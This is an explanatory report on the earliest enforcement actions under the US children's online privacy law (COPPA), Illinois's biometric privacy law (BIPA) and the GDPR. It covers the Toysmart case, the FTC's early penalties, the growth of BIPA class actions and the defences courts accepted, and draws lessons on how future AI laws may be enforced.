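# First enforcement actions under new technology laws, and what they suggest for AI laws

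## What counts as a first enforcement action, and why does it matter?

An enforcement action is a formal step that a government, or in some cases a private person, takes to hold a company or person to a law. The first enforcement action under a statute is the earliest lawsuit, charge, fine or agreed order against a named party. Warning letters do not count, and neither do requests for information, since many companies that receive one never face a case.

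Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) are so recent that few have produced any cases. Earlier laws on new technologies have a longer record. Three of the best documented cover children's data online, body measurements such as fingerprints, and personal data in general. Their early cases give at least a rough idea of what happens when someone first uses such a law.

### Three laws and their penalties

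Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998 and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write and enforce the rules, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*. A site or app that is aimed at children under 13, or whose operator knows it collects their data, must post a privacy policy, notify parents directly and get their verifiable consent before collecting the data. The FTC's compliance guide accepts a signed form, a card payment or a phone call to trained staff, among other methods. State attorneys general can also enforce the law, according to *Children's Privacy* by EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It normally rises with inflation every January, but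 *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, by White House budget director Vought (2026), told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, requires a private company to explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and to get the person's written consent, before it takes a biometric identifier. The Act defines this term as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and excludes photographs. The Act names no agency to enforce it. Instead, Section 20 (*Right of action*) creates a private right of action, which lets the people affected sue for themselves. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater.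 These fixed sums are called statutory damages, and people can claim them without proving a loss. BIPA puts no ceiling on the total, so 100,000 workers who clock in by fingerprint could claim $100 million for one negligent violation each.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016, has applied since May 2018. Organisations need a lawful basis, such as consent, to handle personal data, and people have the right to see their data and, in some cases, to have it erased. A data protection authority in each member state enforces the regulation. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €2 billion.

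### From enactment to appeal

A law's duties begin to bind on its effective date, which can be long after its enactment. COPPA's duties began eighteen months after enactment, on 21 April 2000, because the FTC first had to write the COPPA Rule, which it issued in November 1999. Companies had just over two years to prepare for the GDPR. Illinois made BIPA effective the day it became law, 3 October 2008. Opponents can disrupt this timetable with a pre-enforcement challenge, a lawsuit that asks a court to block a law before anyone has enforced it. Some laws also contain a cure period, during which an accused company can fix a violation and avoid the penalty.

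Once the duties apply, a case may start from a complaint by a customer, a rival or a campaign group, or from the enforcer's own checks. The investigation that follows is usually not public. The FTC (2025), in an overview of its powers, describes its inquiries before a complaint as generally non-public. It can compel documents, testimony and written answers through a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena. Few of these inquiries become public. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* (2022) counted 80 formal investigations of possible COPPA violations open between May 2017 and May 2022, and 11 announced cases. Many of the 80 were still running, so the share that leads to an announced case may end up higher than one in seven. But the count leaves out inquiries that staff dropped before seeking a formal demand, and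 including them would lower the share.

When the FTC has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, it can issue an administrative complaint or sue in federal court. An administrative law judge hears the evidence on a complaint. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, the company can appeal the commissioners' decision to a federal appeals court, and the loser there can ask the Supreme Court to review it. The FTC must sue in federal court if it wants civil penalties. Most European data protection authorities can investigate, decide and fine without going to court, and a company that disagrees must appeal. Under BIPA, plaintiffs sue without an official investigation, often on behalf of a class of people in the same position, and the evidence comes out as the two sides exchange documents.

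Many cases end before a judge decides anything. All 11 of the FTC's announced cases in that five-year period ended in consent orders or agreements, which are binding settlements with an authority, usually without any admission of fault. A company that breaches such a settlement can face further penalties, but nobody has ruled on what the law means. If the FTC instead wins a litigated administrative case and issues a final order against an unfair or deceptive practice, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, which a consent order doesn't allow. This difference matters more for conduct that no rule yet covers than for COPPA, where any breach of the rule already carries a penalty. Settlements also allow a novel remedy, meaning a penalty or order that no court has yet approved, to become routine without a judge ever examining it.

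### Which case came first?

Which COPPA case came first depends on whether only cases with civil penalties count. In April 2001 the FTC (2001) announced settlements with three groups of website operators and described them as its first civil penalty cases under the COPPA Rule. But the agency's *Children's Privacy* page also lists a case against Toysmart.com, a failed online toy seller, dated 21 July 2000, which the FTC called at the time "the first charge brought under COPPA". Both descriptions are accurate, because the Toysmart settlement carried no civil penalty. The Toysmart case came three months after the effective date, while the 2001 settlements came almost a year after it.

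There are other candidates for the first COPPA action. The FTC sued Toysmart on 10 July 2000 over the planned sale of its customer data, but added the COPPA charge only in an amended complaint eleven days later. That same month, the FTC emailed scores of children's websites to warn them about the law. Its list also includes two 1999 cases about children's data, against the web host GeoCities and the firm Liberty Financial, but those predate the COPPA Rule and relied on the older ban on deceptive practices. If a first action is the first formal use of the law itself against a named party, it is the amended Toysmart complaint of 21 July 2000. The April 2001 cases were the first with a penalty, which is a more useful milestone for some purposes.

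### Why early cases get so much attention

The first court to fill a gap in a statute's wording gives later courts something to follow. *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999), a study of judicial opinions on the US Family and Medical Leave Act, explains how early opinions might shape the way later judges read the same statute.

Early cases also show what violations cost in practice. In 2000 the FTC told website owners that they risked penalties of up to $11,000 per violation, but owners couldn't tell from that figure how many violations the agency would count or how much less it would accept in a settlement. The operators in the April 2001 cases paid a total of $100,000, less than the maximum for ten violations.

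The choice of target is also informative. The FTC estimated in 2022 that its COPPA work took up the equivalent of 9 to 11 full-time staff a year, far too few to pursue every children's app, so the agency has to choose. Other companies can look at its choices and guess whether they might be next. If they are worried enough to change their conduct, the result is general deterrence, the effect of a penalty on companies other than the one that pays it.

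### Why early cases can mislead

All of this assumes that the first cases are a fair guide to the law, which they may not be. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides court users into one-shotters, who litigate rarely, such as people getting divorced, and repeat players, who have many similar cases over time, such as insurance companies and prosecutors. Both care about the result of the case, but repeat players also care about the rule it will set, because that rule will govern their later cases. So they settle when they expect a bad rule, even if they have to pay more than the single case seems to justify, and go to judgment when they expect a good one. One-shotters have little reason to refuse the money. Over the years, precedents therefore tilt towards repeat players, even if judges are unbiased.

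In one of Galanter's examples, the US Solicitor General, who controls the government's appeals to the Supreme Court, approved an appeal in only a tenth of the cases the government lost and could have appealed, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

Under COPPA, the FTC is a repeat player and a small website is not, so from Galanter's argument we would expect the agency to settle any case it might lose. All eleven cases did settle, but that would fit equally well if companies settled because fighting costs more than the fine. The parties in BIPA cases are harder to classify, since an employee may sue only once while the law firm behind the suit brings dozens.

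Galanter acknowledged limits to the idea, since a repeat player cannot fight every case and few lawsuits involve any dispute about what the rules are. The argument also assumes that settlements set no precedent. Galanter conceded that this is less true where lawyers share information about settlements, and it is also less true for regulators, which publish theirs. Still, *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, a later review, found that a large body of research supports the relative success of repeat players. The 1999 study of family leave cases describes a version of the problem that it calls "losing by winning". Workers who get what they want in a dispute often drop out of the judicial record, so the law develops without their cases.

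Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, arrived at a similar warning without needing repeat players at all. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), lay out the model. Place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant strayed from the legal standard. On one side of the standard the defendant wins, and on the other the plaintiff does. Neither party knows exactly where its case sits, so each estimates the position with some error and converts the estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial only if

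*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of that probability, *d* is the defendant's estimate of the same probability, *J* is the sum at stake, and *C* and *S* are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the parties $20,000 more than settling. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff puts its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the legal standard, it sees a 50% chance of winning. A defendant who places the case one standard deviation (one typical error) further towards the safe side sees a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both sides instead place the case two standard deviations further towards the safe side, the chances become 2.2% and 0.1%. The gap is now about two points,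 so they settle, although they disagree about the facts as much as before. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, while clear violations and clearly hopeless claims tend to settle.

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials, has found only modest support. Their underlying point, that tried cases are not a random sample, has held up much better. Klerman and Lee find that nearly all later models, and most of the data, agree with it. However, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) used records of closed cases in New York and found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, which could mean that selection effects are small or absent. The same article shows that versions of the standard models could produce this pattern too, so it is mainly a reason for caution about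 the size of the effect.

Priest and Klein's model assumes that both sides know the legal standard and disagree only about the facts. Nobody yet knows the standard under a new statute, which should widen the disagreement and send more cases to trial. But if the extra cost of a trial exceeds the penalty at stake, the right-hand side of the formula is greater than 1, so no difference of opinion can be large enough to cause a trial, and the case settles. An enforcer that starts with small companies and modest penalties may therefore go years without a ruling, however unclear the law is.

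### Two measures of time

Two intervals make such different laws comparable. One is the time from the effective date to the first enforcement action, which is three months for COPPA. It starts at the effective date because no company can break the law before then. Starting at enactment would add eighteen months to COPPA's figure and nothing to BIPA's.

The other interval runs from the first action to the first binding court ruling, meaning one that resolves a disputed point about the law or the penalty. An order the parties agreed to does not count, even if a judge signed it. A trial court's decision normally binds only the parties, so if an appeal court later settled the same point, that date is worth including too.

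The time to a first enforcement action reflects how ready the enforcer is, while the time from that action to a ruling mostly reflects whether any defendant thinks a fight is worth the money. The first case can therefore come quickly, and a ruling can still take a very long time. When nobody has used a law yet, the fair comparison is with older laws at the same age. If a pre-enforcement challenge succeeds, the court rules before there is any action to count from.

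## How did the first children's privacy cases come within a year?

The FTC had a head start on COPPA, which helps explain why the first charge came after three months and the first penalties within a year. In March 1998, seven months before Congress passed the law, FTC staff surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites, 212 of them apparently aimed at children and young teenagers, according to *Implementing the Children’s Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007), the agency's five-year report to Congress. The agency also knew the rule well because it had written it, and violations were easy to spot. Anyone with a browser could find a registration form that asked a child for a home address and check whether the site asked for a parent's consent first. The FTC sent its warning emails of July 2000 after staff had browsed children's sites for problems in this way.

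### Toysmart's customer list

Toysmart.com sold educational toys online. From September 1999 it promised in its privacy policy never to share customers' information with a third party. On 22 May 2000 the company announced that it was closing and selling its assets, which included a database of names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences and family profiles with children's names and birthdates. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed its privacy seal to Toysmart, alerted the FTC, whose staff found the customer list for sale. Toysmart's creditors petitioned to put it into bankruptcy, and on 10 July the FTC sued to stop the sale.

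When the FTC announced a settlement with Toysmart on 21 July, it added a COPPA charge that the company had collected the names, email addresses and ages of children under 13 without telling their parents or getting parental consent. Toysmart had announced its closure only a month after COPPA began to apply to it. The FTC could hardly have brought a charge so soon if it had not already been investigating the firm for another reason, so the three-month figure is due in good part to luck.

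The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only together with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related market that agreed to follow the old privacy policy and to get customers' consent before using their data in new ways. If the bankruptcy court did not approve a sale or reorganisation within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list. It had to immediately delete the data it had collected in breach of COPPA. Commissioner Thompson, who voted for the settlement, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* that this deletion effectively resolved the COPPA charge.

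The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, and both dissenters objected to the sale. Sheila Anthony wanted customers to have notice and a choice before another company got their data. Orson Swindle opposed any sale, because "'never' really means never". Nobody bought the list, and the first COPPA case ended without any argument about COPPA. In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed, according to *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001).

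### Three settlements for an anniversary

The first penalties came on 19 April 2001, two days before the rule was a year old. Girlslife.com offered advice columns, contests and pen-pal pages to girls aged 9 to 14. BigMailbox.com and Looksmart, which ran insidetheweb.com, supplied the site's free email accounts and message boards. The FTC alleged that all three operators collected details such as children's full names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers without their parents' consent, and demanded more information than the activities needed. None had a privacy policy that met the law. BigMailbox had also falsely claimed that children under 13 could not open an account without a parent's consent, and had passed children's details to other companies.

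The operators of Girlslife.com paid $30,000 and the other two companies paid $35,000 each. All three had to delete everything they had collected from children since 21 April 2000, a type of order the FTC much later extended to algorithms. For five years they also had to link to the FTC's children's privacy page and send the agency information about their compliance, according to *COPPA Turns One*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Youth Today's *Websites That Invade Youth Privacy Take Hits* reports that Girlslife.com then withdrew the services that required personal information, BigMailbox barred children under 13, and insidetheweb.com redirected visitors to another site that asked only for an email address.

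The FTC later described these first targets as children's sites that collected extensive personal information without notice or consent, which left little to argue about. It can be hard to decide whether a site is "directed to children", because the rule lists many factors, including subject matter, the age of the models and the use of animated characters. But a site for girls aged nine and up raises less doubt than most. By the earlier reasoning about which disputes settle, clear violations like these are the least likely to reach a judge.

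The law on civil penalties also lowered the amounts. The FTC must consider how culpable a company is, whether it has done the same thing before, how much it can pay, and whether the penalty would put it out of business. No company could have a record of COPPA violations in the law's first year, and a small website had little money.

The timing was partly a matter of publicity. The FTC presented the settlements as marking the rule's first anniversary, and on the same day it approved a second "safe harbor" programme, an industry scheme whose members count as complying with COPPA if they follow its guidelines. Jodie Bernstein, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, praised the industry's progress and promised action against companies that did not comply. The FTC announced another case, against the toy maker Ohio Art, on the second anniversary. It told Congress in 2007 that it used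 such announcements to teach businesses and consumers about the rule. The gap of almost exactly a year before the first penalty may therefore reflect the FTC's press calendar as much as how quickly it could investigate.

### From children's sites to social networks

By the end of 2006 the FTC had brought eleven penalty cases, counting the April 2001 settlements as three, and had obtained just over $1.8 million in total. The amounts below come from the FTC's 2007 report and its announcements at the time.

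| Filed | Company | Penalty | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Girls' Life, BigMailbox, Looksmart | $100,000 together | Collected children's details without parental consent |
| October 2001 | Lisa Frank (toys and school supplies) | $30,000 | Same, and falsely claimed to require parental consent |
| February 2002 | American Pop Corn | $10,000 | No valid consent in the children's area of a snack brand's site |
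| April 2002 | Ohio Art (Etch A Sketch) | $35,000 | Same, and gave parents no access to their child's data |
| February 2003 | Hershey | $85,000 | No valid consent in children's areas of its sites |
| February 2003 | Mrs. Fields | $100,000 | Same |
| February 2004 | UMG Recordings | $400,000 | General-audience sites knowingly collected children's data |
| February 2004 | Bonzi Software | $75,000 | Same |
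| September 2006 | Xanga (social network) | $1,000,000 | Created 1.7 million accounts for children under 13 |

The text of the 2007 report also gives higher figures for UMG ($450,000) and Bonzi ($85,000), but its footnotes and list of penalties give the lower ones.

The FTC began with easier targets, moving from children's sites to children's sections of general sites, and reached sites for all ages only in 2004. It also had help finding cases. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry body that ran the first safe harbor programme, examined the Lisa Frank site in late 2000, urged the company to fix it, and referred the case to the FTC when the company did not. The site had asked girls for their names, addresses, phone numbers and birth dates, along with their favourite colour and season.

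### What settling every case did

All eleven penalty cases ended in consent orders, so the FTC's interpretation of the rule spread without a court ruling on it. One example is its interpretation of "actual knowledge", the phrase that decides whether COPPA covers a site that is not aimed at children. When the FTC issued the rule in 1999, it explained that an operator has this knowledge if it learns a child's age from a registration form. A company might have argued that it does not know a birth date that sits unread in its database. UMG and Bonzi were the first companies with a reason to argue this, but both settled, and the FTC published a business alert on its interpretation alongside the two cases. In its 2007 report, the FTC cited the Xanga case in support of the same interpretation, although that case had also ended in a consent order.

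The FTC did the same with Ohio Art, pairing the settlement with a guide to writing a privacy policy. By 2007 it had distributed nearly five million copies of its COPPA materials, and its telephone hotline had advised hundreds of website operators on their own sites. Nobody else was offering a rival interpretation, and no state attorney general had notified the FTC of a COPPA case by then. Companies got clear instructions quickly and cheaply, and industry groups told the FTC that they valued the clarity. But if the FTC had read the law too broadly or too narrowly, no judge was in a position to correct it.

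The FTC told Congress that neither the Act nor the rule needed changing, and that its combination of rule-writing, enforcement and outreach had "encouraged a culture of privacy and safety" without undue costs. The evidence was fairly thin, consisting largely of 116 public comments, a falling number of complaints from parents, and the staff's look at popular children's sites. The FTC acknowledged that commenters who thought the benefits outweighed the costs had offered no proof beyond their own experience. Complaints could have fallen because few parents knew what the sites were collecting.

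On the day of the April 2001 settlements, Kathryn Montgomery, president of the Center for Media Education, said that the law had begun to correct some of the worst practices but needed "stronger enforcement". Her group had just found that only 19 of the 50 sites it caught collecting young children's information complied with the rules on parental notice. The penalties were also small compared with the cost of complying. The head of two children's sites, Bonus.com and Headbone.com, told Youth Today that he had spent between $40,000 and $80,000 on changes to comply, while each of the April 2001 settlements was for less than $40,000. The companies that settled then had to comply as well, but a site that waited and was never caught avoided both expenses.

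Xanga's $1 million penalty was a record at the time, and it came to about 59 cents per account. The FTC seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since it told Congress that the agency should seek "increasingly larger civil penalties" where appropriate, to deter others.

### Larger penalties and an amended rule

The penalties grew, but slowly at first. In February 2019 Musical.ly, a video app that its owner ByteDance merged into TikTok, paid $5.7 million, then the FTC's largest children's privacy penalty. *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the money was the smaller part of the settlement. Musical.ly also had to take down every video made by a child under 13, and either destroy the data it had wrongly collected or get parents' consent for it. YouTube settled for far more later that year. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*,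 agreed to a COPPA penalty of $275 million, roughly 150 times the total from the first eleven penalty cases.

The FTC published the first major changes to the COPPA rule in over a decade on 22 April 2025. They took effect that June, but most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The changes include requiring separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the service cannot work without the disclosure, and adding biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. As the deadline approached, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told a Senate committee that COPPA enforcement remained one of the agency's main priorities, as Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* reported.

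Meanwhile the FTC kept enforcing the older duties. In January 2025 the game developer Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million and to block under-16s from making in-game purchases without a parent's consent. In September 2025 Disney, whose subsidiary had once paid to destroy Toysmart's list, agreed to pay $10 million over the collection of data from children who watched its videos on YouTube. According to the FTC, a judge approved the order that December. The Justice Department announced that Disney must also set up a programme to ensure it follows COPPA on YouTube.

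The robot toy maker Apitor settled in the same month over an app that let a third party in China collect children's locations. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the penalty was $500,000, but Apitor will pay nothing if its sworn statements about its finances are true. The FTC also took action against Iconic Hearts, which operates the anonymous messaging app Sendit. *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* (Brandenburg and Vandris, 2026) advises companies to determine whether they have actual knowledge of users under 13, the same question that UMG and Bonzi left unlitigated in 2004.

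The two largest settlements came in August 2026. The Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance in 2024 on a referral from the FTC. On 21 August 2026, it announced a $400 million settlement with no finding of liability (Justice Department 2026). TikTok agreed to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court ended the 2019 Musical.ly order, which requires TikTok to keep records and report to the authorities until 2029. The government argued that TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had changed a great deal since 2024.

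On 18 September, Judge George Wu tentatively refused to end the 2019 order, writing that he could not tell whether ending it was "suitably tailored" to the change in circumstances (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing three days later, he said he would not end it just because the Justice Department had asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described this as a rejection of the entire settlement, while Law360 described only a refusal to end the 2019 order. On Law360's account, the extra $100 million does not fall due. On both accounts, the order still bound TikTok, although both sides had asked to end it and no court had tested it on the merits.

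The other settlement came from a lawsuit that 29 states filed against Meta in 2023, mainly over features that they said were designed to addict young people to Facebook and Instagram, but also over the collection of under-13s' data without parental consent. The case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that about a week later, while the head of Instagram was testifying, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle claims by 47 states. The sum covers all the claims, so it doesn't show what COPPA violations cost, and the deal ended the trial before the court could rule on them.

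## Why did suits under Illinois's biometric law start only in 2015, and which defences worked?

The first suit under BIPA came six and a half years after its effective date, compared with three months for COPPA. In April 2015 an Illinois man sued Facebook over Tag Suggestions, which recognised faces in photos and proposed names for them. A suit against the photo-printing site Shutterfly followed in June. Insler's *How to Ride the Litigation Rollercoaster* quotes the federal court in the Shutterfly case, which wrote in December 2015 that it was "unaware of any judicial interpretation of the statute".

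### Why nobody sued earlier

Companies had given people grounds to sue long before 2015. An employee of the hamburger chain White Castle later alleged that since about 2004 it had made staff scan a finger to see their pay stubs, but had asked for her consent only in 2018.

Part of the explanation is that Illinois gave no agency the job of finding violations. The obvious first defendant, Pay By Touch, was already bankrupt when the legislature passed BIPA. Its fingerprint payment system had run in Illinois grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and the bankruptcy left thousands of customers not knowing what would happen to their fingerprints. FTC staff could check a children's website from their desks, but a missing consent form in a staff room is much harder to see from outside. Few Facebook users would have guessed that a suggested name tag in a photo meant the company had stored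 measurements of their face.

The technology also took time to spread. Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in 2010. Fingerprint time clocks, which stop workers from clocking in for absent friends, came to cost only a few hundred dollars. The slow spread helps explain the timing of the photo cases, but not why nobody sued employers like White Castle earlier.

Money probably mattered more. A $1,000 claim will not cover the cost of a lawsuit, so a lawyer has to bring a class action for thousands of people. BIPA awards legal fees only to the winning side, and before 2015 no ruling showed whether a court would accept claims from people who had lost nothing. Lawyers got some encouragement in 2016, when the tanning chain L.A. Tan, which scanned customers' fingerprints, agreed to pay $1.5 million in the first class settlement under the law.

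A rush of suits followed. Insler's *Understanding the Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation Explosion* counts more than 30 suits against employers between July and October 2017, and describes internet advertisements telling people who had "been fingerprinted for a job" that they could be owed money. By early 2019 plaintiffs had sued more than 200 companies, mostly over time clocks. By early 2023 they had filed well over a thousand suits. The order of events suggests that the L.A. Tan settlement helped set off the rush, although publicity about the Facebook and Google cases could have had the same effect.

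### Photographs, fingerprints and exemptions

BIPA excludes photographs and information derived from them, so Shutterfly and Google argued that facial measurements taken from a photo fall outside the law. The wording gives that argument some support, but the judges in *Norberg v. Shutterfly* (2015) and *Rivera v. Google* (2017) both refused to dismiss the cases. The judge in *Rivera* read the definition as protecting any scan of face geometry, whether the company measures a live face or a picture of one. On this reading, the exclusion covers the photos in an album but not facial measurements that a company extracts from them. Insler found in 2019 that the argument had not yet succeeded at the dismissal stage. Facebook and Google both settled later, so neither case produced a final judgment on the point.

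Union Pacific, which scanned the fingers of truck drivers entering its Illinois rail yards, similarly argued that the scans were not fingerprints because they would not meet the standard the Illinois State Police use in criminal investigations. Judge LaShonda Hunt rejected this argument in August 2026, according to Cities 92.9's *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific* (2026). She held that a scan counts as a fingerprint if its pattern of ridges is distinctive enough to identify the person, whether or not it meets the police standard. She also allowed the case, which began in 2020, to proceed as a class action that could include more than 22,000 drivers.

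A company has a better defence if it never had the data. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. That defence depends on the details of the product and the complaint. Two months earlier a federal judge had let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead, according to *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (Bilyk, 2026).

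Some organisations have escaped through exemptions:

| Defence | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health care data is exempt | *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, Illinois Supreme Court, 2023 | Accepted for hospital staff who scan a finger to open medicine cabinets |
| Federal labour law sends union members' claims to arbitration | *Walton v. Roosevelt University*, Illinois Supreme Court, 2023 | Accepted |
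| Workers' compensation law is the only remedy for injuries at work | *McDonald v. Symphony Bronzeville Park*, Illinois Supreme Court, 2022 | Rejected |
| Government contractors are exempt | Union Pacific's appeal, Seventh Circuit, September 2026 | Accepted only for work done under the government contract |

Courts have declined to expand most of these exemptions. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an eyewear company's "virtual try-on" tool, which places glasses on an image of the customer's face. The court said the trial judge had dismissed the case too early, without enough evidence on whether the health care exemption applied, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

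The contractor ruling came in a separate suit by truck drivers. BIPA exempts a contractor "when working" for a public body, and Union Pacific has contracts with Metra, the Chicago commuter railway. The company took this to mean "during the time" of such a contract, which would have shielded all its fingerprint scanning, even scans unrelated to Metra. Cities 92.9's *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds* (2026) reports that Judge Frank Easterbrook adopted the narrower meaning, "in the course of" the public work. Every Illinois appellate judge who had considered the question had read it the same way.

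### Servers outside Illinois

Illinois statutes do not normally apply to events elsewhere, so when a transaction crosses state lines, the events behind the claim must have happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Facebook kept its face templates, the measurements it used to recognise people, in nine data centres outside Illinois, and argued that the violations therefore happened outside the state. At the very least, it said, each class member would need a small trial to establish where their photo was taken, uploaded and scanned. That would have made a class action unworkable.

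In *Patel v. Facebook*, Ikuta (2019) rejected the argument that courts would have to decide separately for each class member where the violation happened. She was writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. If a violation happens where the person uses Facebook, every class member was in Illinois. If it happens where a server builds the template, the answer is also the same for everyone. A judge could therefore decide the question once for the whole class. Ikuta also thought it reasonable to infer that the legislature meant to protect people in Illinois even when some of the processing takes place elsewhere. She did not decide where a violation happens, and Facebook settled before the trial judge had to.

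Google had already failed with this defence in *Rivera*, where Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photos in the state. The judge called the issue "complex" and left Google free to raise it again with more evidence. In *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), Shutterfly made a related constitutional argument, that Illinois was in effect regulating other states. The judge rejected it because the suit covered only photos uploaded in Illinois.

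In 2016 Facebook persuaded a federal judge in Illinois that he lacked jurisdiction over it in another man's suit, because running a website that people in Illinois can open is not enough of a connection with the state. Shutterfly lost the same argument because it shipped products to Illinois. Facebook gained little from its win, since it then had to defend the claim in California.

### Suing without an injury

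The defence with the most at stake was that nobody had been harmed. In 2014 the Six Flags amusement park near Chicago scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumb for a season pass while he was on a school trip. His mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued because the park had not given the written notice or obtained the written consent that BIPA requires. She did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the thumbprint.

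BIPA allows "any person aggrieved" by a violation to sue, and judges disagreed about whether that included people like the Rosenbachs. A federal judge ruled against a woman who had used her fingerprint to open a rented locker, reasoning that she must have known the company would keep the print until she collected her belongings. A Cook County judge reached the opposite conclusion in a case about a tanning salon. In 2017 an Illinois appeals court sided with Six Flags, holding that a "technical" violation without some injury or adverse effect was not enough to sue. Insler describes this as apparently the first Illinois appellate decision on the law. Upholding that ruling would have ended most of the time-clock suits.

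In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court and held that people can sue under the biometric law without showing actual harm. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Supreme Court Decides Actual Harm Not Required to Bring Claim* sets out the reasoning. Illinois's statute on the confidentiality of AIDS tests also lets "aggrieved" people sue, and a violation of their rights under it is enough. Dictionary definitions supported the same reading. The court also reasoned that the legislature wanted to prevent the theft of biometric data because nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint, so it would make little sense to have people wait for the damage before they could sue. It considered private suits as important to the law as the consent rules, because the threat of a suit gives companies a reason to comply.

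This did not settle the matter in federal courts, which under the US Constitution can hear a case only if the plaintiff has a "concrete" injury, even if a statute allows the suit. Breaking a rule without creating a real risk is not enough. Ikuta contrasted Facebook's face templates with a car park's receipt that showed a customer's full card expiry date. Only the customer saw the receipt, so the violation exposed nothing to anyone else. Facebook could use a template to pick a person out of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day, and to work out when that person had been at a particular place. She concluded that collecting the template without consent was itself the harm that BIPA exists to prevent.

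The law firm Crowell's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook’s Article III Argument; Biometric Lawsuit Will Proceed* (2019) noted that the ruling left the federal appeals courts divided. The Second Circuit, in New York, had found no such injury in 2017 in a case about a basketball video game that scanned players' faces. The Seventh Circuit took a position close to Ikuta's in 2020, in a case about a workplace vending machine that took fingerprints.

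Arguing that the plaintiff suffered no concrete injury can keep a claim out of federal court, but Illinois courts follow the *Rosenbach* ruling and will hear the same claim. Google won on this argument before a federal judge in *Rivera* in December 2018. Plaintiffs then took the claims to state court, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million.

### How a judge's doubts added $100 million

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal in January 2020, and later that month the company agreed to pay $550 million. Judge James Donato, who had to approve the deal, was reluctant. The payment came to about $80 for each of the roughly 6.9 million class members, while the law set minimum damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, and he asked why the class should accept so steep a discount. By July the two sides had raised the settlement to $650 million, which Donato approved in February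 2021.

At the statutory minimum of $1,000 each, the class could have claimed $6.9 billion, more than ten times even the larger sum. Only about 22% of the class filed claims, so those who did received at least $345 each, over a third of the minimum. Judges often approve class settlements without asking for more money, but Donato's questions raised this one by as much as the whole Google settlement. The fixed sum in the statute helped by giving him a figure to measure the offer against.

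### How many violations does one employee make?

Claims in the Facebook class action were counted per person. Counting was harder in suits against employers, because a worker who clocks in by fingerprint may scan the same finger thousands of times, and BIPA did not make clear whether each scan was a separate violation.

In the first BIPA case to reach a jury, truck drivers sued the railway BNSF over fingerprint scans at its Illinois yards. BNSF blamed the contractor that ran the gates, but in October 2022 a federal jury in Chicago found that BNSF had recklessly or intentionally broken the law 45,600 times, about once for each driver. At $5,000 per violation, the judgment was $228 million.

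The Illinois Supreme Court then issued two rulings in February 2023. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, it gave people five years to sue for any BIPA violation. The employer had argued for one year, the limit for some other privacy claims.

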